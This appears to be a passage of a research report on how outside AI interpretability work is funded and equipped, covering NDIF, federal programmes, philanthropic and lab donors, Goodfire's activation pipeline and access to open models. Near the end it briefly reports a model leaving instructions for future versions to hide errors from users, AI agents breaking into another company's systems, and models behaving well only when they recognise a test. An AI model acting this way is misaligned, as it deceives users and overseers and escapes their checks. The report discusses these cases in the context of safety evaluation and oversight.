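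*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes what it takes to host models without NDIF. The team built a European version of the service at a university of applied sciences in Ansbach, Germany, on a server with eight processors, each with 48 gigabytes of memory. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters took up five processors, one with 8 billion took two, and the small, old GPT-2 took the last. The software could not share a processor between models, so no model could use memory that another left free.

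A group could also rent processors. If a suitable one costs $3 an hour, eight cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. A group that rented them only while running experiments, for 5% of the month, would pay about $880. For a well-organised group, then, NDIF mainly saves the time it takes to set up and load a large model. It saves more for a student who has no budget or wants to try an idea for ten minutes.

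### NDIF's money, models and users

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research in the United States, announced the $9 million award for NDIF in 2024. Northeastern leads the project, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois provides the computers. The award runs from May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal record. NSF had committed $6.19 million of it by August 2025. Agencies often release long awards in stages, and later stages usually depend on available funds.

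NDIF's $9 million over four years comes to $2.25 million a year, which would pay between two and six researchers at the salaries Anthropic advertised in June 2026. NDIF has to pay for software engineers and user training as well as research. Its training programme works with a network of 63 universities and colleges, and people who don't write code can run experiments through a website called Workbench.

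By mid-2026 the service was open and free, and it featured four models. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 processors and six older machines with four A40 processors each.

| Model | Parameters | Approximate memory for the weights | NDIF's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 gigabytes | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | Hot |
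| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 gigabytes | Warm |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 670 gigabytes, at one byte per parameter | Warm |

"Hot" presumably means that a model is ready to use immediately, and "warm" that it needs time to load. The eight H200s together have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, enough for either of the two largest models but not both. An American university researcher can therefore examine a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but may have to wait for access.

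These models came out in July 2024 and January 2025, so they were well behind the frontier by 2026. NDIF can host only models that companies release. It has also listed gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. NDIF brings the models that academics study closer to the best open ones, but it doesn't narrow the gap between open and closed models.

To close the second gap, Bau has proposed that a company could host its secret model with nnsight, which would let outsiders read and change activations without receiving the weights. To prevent theft, the host would limit how much data users could download. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, so if all users together could download 10 gigabytes a day, stealing it would take at least 200 days. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also say that companies could adopt the system, but no frontier lab appears to have done so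 for outside researchers. A company might still worry that activations would help competitors copy its model, even if the weights were safe.

NDIF says that more than 110 published papers have used the service or nnsight, and its chat server has over 1,200 members. Anyone can run nnsight on their own hardware, so some of those papers may not have used NDIF's computers. Many people also join a chat server without running an experiment. NDIF does not appear to publish its number of active users. The computers are available to researchers and students who have an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

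NDIF has not announced how it will pay for the service after April 2028.

### University groups and their outside ties

Bau's group at Northeastern depends on philanthropists as well as the government. NSF pays for NDIF, while Open Philanthropy supported Bau and five of his co-authors on the nnsight paper. Open Philanthropy also backed EleutherAI, Apollo Research and Timaeus, so a change in its priorities could affect organisations that look independent. A fellowship and a small grant from Manifund, a charitable funding platform, supported two more co-authors. This mix protects the group from losing all its funding at once, but the philanthropic grants could not replace NDIF's computers.

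The group has already lost Samuel Marks, a researcher whom Open Philanthropy had supported, to Anthropic. The group's earlier work was unaffected, and nnsight remained available to everyone. But postdoctoral researchers don't have tenure, so it gives them no reason to stay.

Leading academics often have a second role elsewhere. Berkeley's Jacob Steinhardt, for example, also has a role at Transluce. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who came to Harvard from Google, have combined their professorships with posts at the company. Sigurd Schacht and Carsten Lanquillon, who co-authored the European version of NDIF, also work for COAI Research, an organisation outside the universities.

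These ties carry different risks. If Transluce lost its donors, Steinhardt would still have a university post and could continue some of the research with students. A professor who works part-time for a frontier lab would also keep the university post if the lab cut its research, but could lose access to the lab's models and data. The professor may also hesitate to criticise the lab or study subjects its managers dislike. A university can require its staff to disclose outside jobs, which lets readers judge the risk.

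People at these institutions also work together to influence public funding. In March 2025, NDIF (2025) published recommendations to NSF and the White House science office, written with Tom McGrath of Goodfire, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. They argued that interpretability would help the United States dominate AI. Four months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a programme on interpretability, the control of AI systems and their resistance to attack. It is unclear whether the recommendations influenced the plan.

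### AI Forge and other new federal programmes

That programme is AI Forge. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, developed it jointly with NSF and in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another federal body. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for universities, argues that companies neglect some of the military's problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. It sets five challenges under the heading of interpretability:

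- find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions, and predict how they will behave under stress
- explain failures that develop over many steps, without access to the model's internals
- automate explanations without producing ones that are fluent but false
- trace how AI agents form goals, make plans and use tools
- evaluate AI systems that do science at a level human experts can't easily check

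The second and fifth do not require anyone to examine a model's internal computation, so there may be less money for interpretability in the strict sense than the heading suggests. The first fits university research well. DARPA wants methods that can establish causes, while many current methods find only correlations. Activation patching is a simple example of the kind of experiment involved.

Frontier AI companies helped choose these challenges. Eight of them attended a workshop in January 2026 with officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and DARPA says the participants agreed on the list. It also hopes the research will create ways for the companies to invest in these subjects later. Companies can usefully tell academics which problems industry can't solve, but public money that follows their advice gives less protection against a mistake the whole industry is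 making.

The grants also last only 12 months, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but apparently not cloud computing, for which applicants submit separate estimates. DARPA plans to update the challenges every six months. A professor could use a grant to pay a doctoral student for about a fifth of a degree, and would then need to find more money, perhaps for a different challenge. This timetable is close to that of Anthropic's interpretability team, and it gives up much of the long-term support that is supposed to distinguish public funding.

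DARPA expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so a company could not keep them private. It also promises universities access to frontier-scale computing and models. This access could be valuable if it includes the models' activations, but the first round offers cloud computing and credits, which might only let researchers send prompts and read the answers.

Universities are interested. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, and in August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, including Northeastern, Berkeley and Harvard, but no active projects. Each university may enter only one proposal per round, so most of the interested researchers will have to wait or seek other funding.

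A second programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), provides computing power for research of every kind. NSF started it as a pilot in January 2024. It has since supported over 800 projects, and NDIF is one of its users. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NAIRR is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. In September, NSF set up an operations centre for NAIRR with $35 million over five years, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will run the centre. That money should last about three years longer than NDIF's award. However, it pays for coordination and support across all of science, and interpretability researchers have to compete for computing time with people who use AI to identify crop pests or plan cancer treatment.

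NAIRR also depends partly on AI companies. Its more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, supply some of the resources researchers use. A partner could offer less if its priorities changed, although the federal supercomputers would still be available.

NSF is also putting $75 million into open models for science, according to its *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, leads the project. The award is more than eight times the size of NDIF's, and the resulting models could give services like NDIF more to host if companies released fewer of their own.

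### How steady federal money is

Politicians can change their priorities as suddenly as companies can. The White House's budget request for 2026 would have cut NSF's total budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut, but a university group planning a four-year project could not have known it would. As of FedScoop's 2025 article *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*, Congress had also not authorised a full-scale NAIRR, despite support from both parties. Without that authorisation, a later administration could close the programme more easily.

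So far AI has done better than many other subjects. NSF says on its page *Super Intelligence* that it invests over $700 million a year in the field. The page also shows how closely the agency follows the White House. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told NSF to use the term "super intelligence" in its communications, and it has begun to rename its AI programmes. The new name does not harm the research itself, but the administration might also try to direct which research NSF chooses.

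Federal money can still make the field less vulnerable to funding cuts, because the government and the labs do not usually cut research for the same reasons. Suppose the labs and the government each have a 20% chance of sharply cutting interpretability research in any given year. If those risks are independent, the chance that both make cuts in the same year is 4%. In practice the risks are partly related, since a collapse in enthusiasm for AI could affect both. But a fall in AI companies' share prices would not directly reduce an NSF award, though it could hurt Goodfire's investors and Transluce's donors at the same time.

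If NSF did not renew NDIF's award, the software would still be available, because the code for both nnsight and the service is public. The European project shows that others can reuse it. The team at Ansbach set up its version as part of a master's programme and tested it with 16 researchers from seven countries for about six weeks in 2025. The researchers sent more than 700 requests on the busiest day and rated it 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. They also reported slow activation downloads and occasional interruptions, and models spread over several processors sometimes crashed.

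Other shared tools are improving too. Neuronpedia (2026) describes software that generates text about seven times faster than before, while letting researchers read and change activations at 34 points in a model. Groups with good computers could therefore carry on without NDIF, but a student at a small college would probably have to return to small models until somebody else paid for the processors.

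## The sceptical view, and who pays for independent research

Sceptics would point out that most of the people who might pay for those processors made their money in technology, often in AI itself. In their view, an outside group can have its own charter and board, and take no orders from a lab, but still rely on the labs for investment, donations, contracts, models and its staff's next jobs. How well the group does then depends on how well the labs do.

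Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now heads the nonprofit behind the messaging app Signal, has made a similar argument about AI research in general. According to Shah, she argues in *The steep cost of capture* that language models depend more on big companies' computing power, data and budgets than on new science, so academics need close ties to those companies to succeed. In her view, these academics praise the technology to please their donors but look impartial, which helps the companies win government funding, and most of that money ends up back with the companies. Public programmes that pay for cloud computing do send some of their money to these companies. Whittaker also claims that researchers shun sceptics, but this fits interpretability less well, since outside researchers have published severe criticism of SAEs, a method the labs had promoted.

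EleutherAI, which Stella Biderman directs, says that a few large technology companies and startups dominate large-scale AI research because the work is expensive and needs unusual skills. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that labs have hired away Biderman's employees at three or four times their previous pay. It describes nonprofit AI labs as caught between defending their mission to increasingly wary donors and becoming companies. Apollo Research made its case to donors for more than two years before it became a company.

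Money is probably the easiest of these ties to check, because many funders publish what they give.

### Coefficient Giving and other large donors

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives far more to AI safety than any other philanthropic funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, puts Coefficient's public grants in the field at about $400 million in 2025 and forecasts about $1 billion in 2026. That is roughly 70% of what the listed funders gave in 2025 and a little over half of what they are expected to give in 2026. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice. The figures cover all AI safety work, so interpretability received only part of the money.

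The range of funders seems to be widening, but most of the large ones have some link to an AI company. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors. All four are behind funders in this table.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to an AI company |
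|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Main donors are Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises many wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Was once called the Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Main donor is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first round |
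| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Main donors are Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt |

The four funders linked to that round account for about two thirds of the 2026 money in this table. An early investment does not prove that a donor depends on Anthropic now. Some of these investors may have sold their shares, and Moskovitz and Schmidt first became rich through Facebook and Google. But the companies that own those businesses have also bet heavily on AI, so a general fall in AI valuations would still hurt these donors.

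A rich donor can keep giving through a bad year. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in early 2026, implies that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion. Coefficient's expected grants to AI safety in 2026 are about a tenth of that, although some of its money comes from other people. If the fortune fell by half, the same grants would use up a fifth of what was left each year. Coefficient would probably reduce its giving over several years rather than stop suddenly.

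If a lab cut interpretability research, Coefficient would have no financial reason to follow, and it could give more to make up for the cut. In 2025 it asked for proposals in technical AI safety, including model transparency. However, it usually finds grantees through its own research instead of open applications, so much depends on what its staff believe. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A simpler explanation is that Coefficient and Anthropic share many beliefs, which is likely because Coefficient was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reports that Coefficient has admitted to holding "a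 concentrated share" of the philanthropic money in the field and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

Coefficient can now give as much as venture investors. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus, which studies how models learn, merged with Resolution and received $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. That is more than Goodfire's largest funding round and about a hundred times Open Philanthropy's two earlier grants to Timaeus combined. Theoretical work can therefore attract a lot of money without a product, but a group that receives so much from one donor would find that donor very hard to replace.

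Smaller funders can help by finding such groups early. Timaeus started with $143,000 in August 2023 from Manifund, which gives each of several people a budget for projects they choose. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, was one of the four who backed Timaeus.

### Donors who own Anthropic shares

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price. That is more than sixty times what all the funders in the bulletin expect to give to AI safety this year. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that about half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge.

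Charities have received little of this money so far. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the founders' promises are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them. Anthropic's shares fell below the listing price within days, and each 10% fall cuts the value of the founders' pledge by about $11 billion.

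If Anthropic cut its interpretability team, a researcher who lost a job there would keep any shares already earned, and could give some to an outside group that took on the work. A fall in AI valuations is a greater danger to such donations, as it is to the gifts from lab employees that made up 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025. This kind of funding can disappear suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund could not pay the grants it had promised, and some recipients had to return money. The repayments followed fraud by FTX's founder, so groups funded by Anthropic's donors are unlikely to face them, but a nonprofit that relied on a pledge to hire people could still run out of money.

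Even if the donors give without conditions, they can still choose whom to support again. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that such donors would hesitate "to bite the hand that feeds them" and favour charities that suit their interests. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, also sees a risk in paying people to hold you accountable, but expects most of Anthropic's employees to honour their pledges.

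Nonprofits have responded in different ways. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from labs. As of early 2026, FAR.AI had not published a policy on donations from lab employees, according to Transformer. Anthropic's critics have continued to speak out despite the prospect of donations. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

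### Grants from the labs and their foundations

Anthropic separately said in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its own shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which might make large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Outside interpretability groups may get little from it. Anthropic says it keeps its interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The company owns the fund outright and chose this legal form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, but this also means outside groups can rely on the fund less. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported in October that the company had not yet explained how it would govern the fund.

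Anthropic supports some outside interpretability researchers through its fellowship programme. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), fellows receive money, mentoring and computing power, and usually publish their work. Anthropic's interpretability team supervises some of them, so a cut to that team could quickly reduce this support.

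The OpenAI Foundation has much more to give. It had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly shares in OpenAI, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

Only part of this money is for AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the programme, said in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was completing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological threats, cybersecurity and young people as well as model safety. OpenAI says the model safety money will go to independent testing, industry standards and basic research that helps to prevent or detect problems. Interpretability could qualify as basic research. But even if the foundation gives generously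 to outsiders, it is not an independent funder, because it controls OpenAI and Zaremba co-founded the company.

OpenAI's earlier giving rose and fell with its plans. Its nonprofit reported expenses of $51 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, the year the company set up a for-profit business, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Much of the work had presumably moved into the new business, and an accounting professor warned that tax forms give a poor picture of OpenAI's activities. In late 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million for outside research on controlling very capable AI, including interpretability. Laboratories and nonprofits could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI launches $10M grants for superhuman AI safety and alignment research*. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team about five months later. The nonprofit's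 payments for 2024 nevertheless include a $950,000 superalignment grant to the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). A grant can therefore outlast the lab team that shares its purpose, but the researchers who receive it have no assurance of another.

Labs have also pooled their money. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in 2023. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, stood between the companies and the researchers as the fund's administrator until the institute began to close in 2025. The Forum, which the same four companies founded, has since announced new grants itself.

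### A government fund with companies inside it

Some government research funds include money from AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) described a fund of over £15 million for research on making AI behave as people intend. The fund later grew to more than £27 million and supported over 60 projects, averaging about £450,000 each. *The Alignment Project*, also from the institute, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the funders, alongside public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

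OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough to support about a dozen projects of average size. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence which projects the institute chose. The projects range from cryptography to cognitive science, so interpretability again gets only part of the funding.

The institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who spend a one-off grant on salaries must find other funding when it ends, regardless of what happens to the labs. The American award for NDIF lasts longer but is also temporary.

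### Investors, customers and two kinds of shock

Goodfire raised $200 million in venture capital in 2025 and 2026. Such funding would quickly become scarce if AI valuations fell. If a lab cut its interpretability research, some investors might see an opportunity, while others might conclude that the technology had no future.

Income from customers is the hardest to judge, because few groups publish it. At Transluce it made up about 20% of funding. A hospital that uses interpretability to check a diagnostic model has no reason to stop because Google DeepMind has changed its plans, but a lab that pays for monitoring might well stop. Even a lab that wanted to continue could run short of cash. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, OpenAI was on course to run through the $122 billion it raised in March 2026 by 2028, so it needs more money from investors.

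| Source | Usual conditions | If labs cut interpretability | If AI valuations fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | A share of the company and a profitable sale later | Could rise or fall | Would fall quickly |
| Coefficient Giving | An agreed purpose for a fixed period | Could rise to fill the gap | Would probably fall over several years |
| Lab founders and employees | Often none, but donors can stop at any time | Little direct effect | Would fall quickly |
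| Labs' own grants and fellowships | Subjects that the lab selects | Would probably fall | Would probably fall |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's own priorities | Uncertain, since it controls OpenAI | Would probably fall |
| Governments | A competition and a fixed end date | Little direct effect | Little direct effect at first |
| Customers | Work that the customer ordered | Falls if the customer is a lab | Would probably fall |

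Sceptics put d, the share of outside work that depends on the labs, close to 1 in the exposure formula. For funding, that looks too high if a lab loses interest in interpretability, but it is much closer to the truth if the whole industry loses value.

### Why many funders may not be safer

A group with many funders can still lose them all at once. Suppose five donors each provide a fifth of a group's budget, each has a 10% chance of stopping in any year, and all five hold shares in the same AI companies. If only a crash in those shares would make them stop, they would all stop together, so the group has a 10% chance of losing its whole budget in any year. Suppose another group has only two funders, who each provide half its budget. If each also has a 10% chance of stopping in any year, but for unrelated reasons, the chance that both stop in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

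| Funders | Chance that all stop in one year | Average share of budget lost |
|---|---|---|
| Five, all of whom stop only in a crash | 10% | 10% |
| Five, with an 8% risk of a crash and a small separate risk each | 8% | 10% |
| Two, with unrelated risks | 1% | 10% |
| Five, with unrelated risks | 0.001% | 10% |

The group with two separate funders has an 18% chance of losing exactly one of them, so it will lose funding more often. But when it does, it will usually still have half its budget, and time to look for more. The best protection is many funders with unrelated risks, which are rare in AI safety.

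FAR.AI's principal supporters, for example, include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The people behind the first three all invested in Anthropic's first round, and the fourth is a think tank that Open Philanthropy helped to start. Having several funders protects FAR.AI well if one programme officer loses interest in its work, but much less if AI shares collapse.

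### Whether industry money changes research

Studies of other fields give the sceptics some support. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 earlier studies, largely about health. Nineteen compared research topics across different sponsors and showed that industry tended to favour products and activities it could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which showed that some companies had deliberately steered research towards topics that helped them in court or in policy debates. The other ten used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware of the risk that sponsors could influence what gets studied. The comparisons cannot fully establish that sponsorship changed what researchers worked on, because a company may fund people who already study topics it likes.

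Babina, He and colleagues (2023) came closer to showing cause and effect in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*. They linked grant records from 22 American universities to publications, patents and careers, and studied researchers whose narrow field had a large, temporary cut in federal funding. After the cuts, these researchers published less and patented more, and private money replaced part of what they had lost. The drop in publications tended to be in more basic research. The paper concluded that the shift from public to private money made results less open and gave corporate funders more control over them.

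A drug company may want to keep a result to itself, whereas AI labs have published many of their interpretability methods and tools and want outsiders to improve them. No comparable study of interpretability grants appears to exist, but the health studies are still a reason to expect labs' money to favour work that helps to sell or monitor models. Babina and colleagues' results suggest that basic research may suffer when public funding ends, even if companies replace some of the money.

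### Labs' money without labs' control

Defenders of lab funding reply that a company can pay for research without directing it. OpenAI argues that labs have no special advantage in many kinds of research, and that outsiders should develop ideas that might not fit any one organisation's plans. It thinks this outside work would matter most if today's main methods stopped working. A lab that believes this has a reason not to direct the researchers it funds.

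Some labs already offer grants with terms meant to protect researchers' independence. Anthropic's *Wellbeing research grants* offers $5 million for studies of how AI affects its users, and promises that recipients will work fully independently and publish openly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that research teams will control their own conclusions and publish negative findings. Neither programme is for interpretability, but both show that labs will accept such terms, at least for sums that are small to them. The terms protect a study once it has begun, but do less to stop researchers from avoiding awkward questions in the hope of another grant.

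Stronger terms would deal with that problem too:

- The lab pays several years' money at the start, in cash, and cannot take it back.
- People with no financial interest in the lab choose the projects.
- Researchers can publish without the lab's approval and keep any access to models that the grant includes.
- The recipient publishes how much of its income comes from each lab and its staff, and limits the total.

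Even a donor who never interferes can go broke, and a nonprofit that keeps its donations in AI shares takes the same risk. An endowment could avoid both risks by selling the shares and buying other assets. EleutherAI's interpretability grant averages $660,000 a year. Paying that permanently would take an endowment of $16.5 million at a 4% annual payout, which is less than 0.02% of the Anthropic founders' pledge at the listing price. If the endowment kept its Anthropic shares and they lost half their value, it could pay only $330,000 a year, at a time when other donors would probably be giving less as well.

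## Which models outside researchers can study

Outside researchers with secure funding still need models to study. Most outsiders download open-weight models, while a few negotiate temporary access to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Researchers disagree about how much important work can be done with open-weight models.

Amodei regarded much of interpretability as basic science that outsiders could do without a lab's resources, and Goodfire has since studied an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to work inside the labs, because severe problems can arise long before a developer releases a model. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. Researchers can use almost any large model to study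 how large models store facts, but they need OpenAI's models and records to learn why its agents broke into another company's systems.

### The gap between open and closed models

In April 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, estimated that its own V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The estimate compares what the models can do, not how they work inside, and two models with similar test scores may reach their answers differently.

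Even the leading models on sale lag behind the most advanced ones. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them by early November, so the oldest was at least three months old. If DeepSeek's estimate still held, outsiders were at least six to nine months behind Anthropic's own researchers. The gap in capability may also be growing. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. At that rate, a six-month gap covers as much progress as 11 months used to.

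A delay of this length probably matters little for research on general mechanisms, since much of the best-known work used models years behind the frontier. It matters more when a behaviour appears first in the strongest models. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Outsiders may find something similar in an open-weight model months later, but by then OpenAI could have trained the next version.

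### How Goodfire studied a trillion-parameter model

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to train an SAE. Goodfire estimated that an SAE for a small model can learn from tens of millions of tokens of text, while one for a model of Kimi's size needs billions. The company used 3 billion, about half as many as English Wikipedia contains.

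The main problem was speed. At 100 tokens a second, the model would have needed about 350 days to read the text. Programs called inference servers run models much faster, but they do it by cutting up texts and mixing them together, which makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which word. Goodfire modified one of these programs, SGLang, and then took the following steps:

1. It prepared all the text in advance, including any answers the model had written. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time, so reading is much faster.
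2. It ran the model on machines with eight graphics processors each. Every processor held part of the weights and did part of each calculation.
3. It recorded activations from one layer, just after the processors had combined their results. Suppose two processors contribute 0.3 and 0.5 to one value. A recording made too early would catch only one of the parts, while a later one gives the correct total of 0.8.
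4. It copied the activations into a spare area of each processor's own memory, which is very quick, so the model could carry on reading.
5. A second process moved the copies to the machine's main memory in the background.
6. A third process sorted, labelled and compressed the activations and wrote them to disk. If the server had joined a text of three tokens to a text of two, this process gave the first three sets of activations to one text and the last two to the other. If the server had cut a long text into pieces of 4,000 tokens, the 500th token of the third piece became number 8,500.

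Each machine handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines finished in about six hours. A simpler method would have taken the same machines nearly a week. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes.

Goodfire does not give the cost. Ten machines with eight processors each, running for six hours, use 480 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $1,440 at $3 an hour. Storage, failed attempts, training the SAE and above all the engineers' salaries would add much more. A well-funded university group could afford the processors, but might struggle to hire people who can modify an inference server.

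With the finished SAE, Goodfire could turn features up or down while Kimi was reasoning. The company considers this useful because a prompt generally changes a model's answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. The demonstration covered only one layer, and SAEs may still miss many of a model's real features, as critics argue. But together with Transluce's work on models of similar size, it is strong evidence that outsiders can study large models.

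### Who supplies the models and tools

Outside researchers choose from models whose weights a handful of companies have published. The publishers include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Meta publishes Llama, and Google, which owns one of the three main frontier labs, publishes Gemma. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, though they are not its strongest.

Google DeepMind also supplies the Gemma Scope tools. To produce the second version, it had to store more than 3,000 times as much data as Goodfire did to cover one layer of one model. The tools save outsiders that work, but they may also affect which models people study, since Gemma is easier to work on than a more capable or more interesting model without such tools.

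Some tools come from outside the frontier labs. The startup Goodfire has released SAEs for two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It developed them for its commercial product, Ember, but researchers elsewhere can use them too.

If every developer stopped releasing weights, the lag would grow by a month each month. A lag of 4.5 months, the middle of DeepSeek's range, would reach 16.5 months after a year. If METR's figure for Anthropic applied to the whole frontier, those 16.5 months would cover as much progress as 31 months did before October 2025. Researchers could still study how networks learn and represent things, but it would be increasingly hard to tell whether their results applied to the models people were using.

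If one frontier lab changed its priorities, other developers would probably keep publishing weights, because the main suppliers compete with one another and several are in China. OpenAI's decisions about its interpretability team, for example, hardly affect a Chinese developer's reasons for publishing weights. But a developer could stop if it overtook its rivals and wanted to protect its lead, and a government could restrict releases. Google could also keep publishing Gemma but stop making interpretability tools for it, and outsiders would then have to make their own, as Goodfire did for Kimi.

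### Which findings carry over

Methods developed on small models have carried over to larger ones better than many people expected. Anthropic developed its SAE technique in 2023 on a toy model with one layer and 512 neurons. It then used the technique on Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code, and deception. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that such features responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, and that researchers could use them to steer the model. Goodfire later applied the technique to Kimi, which is also far larger than the toy model. Outsiders can therefore develop methods on small or open models with some hope that they will work elsewhere.

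A negative result on a small model can be misleading. The deception probes that Boxo and colleagues trained worked well on the best models but failed on the smallest, so a student with access only to a small model might have concluded that the method did not work. A positive result can also mislead, because a method that works on a simple model may work poorly on a large one that reasons at length and uses tools.

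Exact measurements usually do not carry over from one model to another, because each model learns its own arrangement of concepts. Suppose two models have three neurons each, and the direction for "deception" is (0.8, 0, 0.35) in the first and (0, 0.9, 0.1) in the second. If the second model is deceiving someone and its activations are (0, 1, 0), the first model's probe gives a score of 0, while the second model's probe gives 0.9. Researchers can reuse the procedure for making a deception probe, but they must train a new probe for each model, which requires that model's activations.

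Outside researchers can show that a method works on Llama, Qwen and Kimi, but only Anthropic can find out whether it works on Claude, and others will know the result only if Anthropic publishes it. A lab that lost interest in interpretability might not run the test. This limitation is tolerable for basic research but more serious for safety, where the purpose is often to find out whether a particular closed model is dangerous.

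### Why assessors want to work inside the labs

Until recently, labs usually brought in outside testers near the end of development and let them send prompts to an almost finished model. Apollo argues that this is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by sending prompts. And a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

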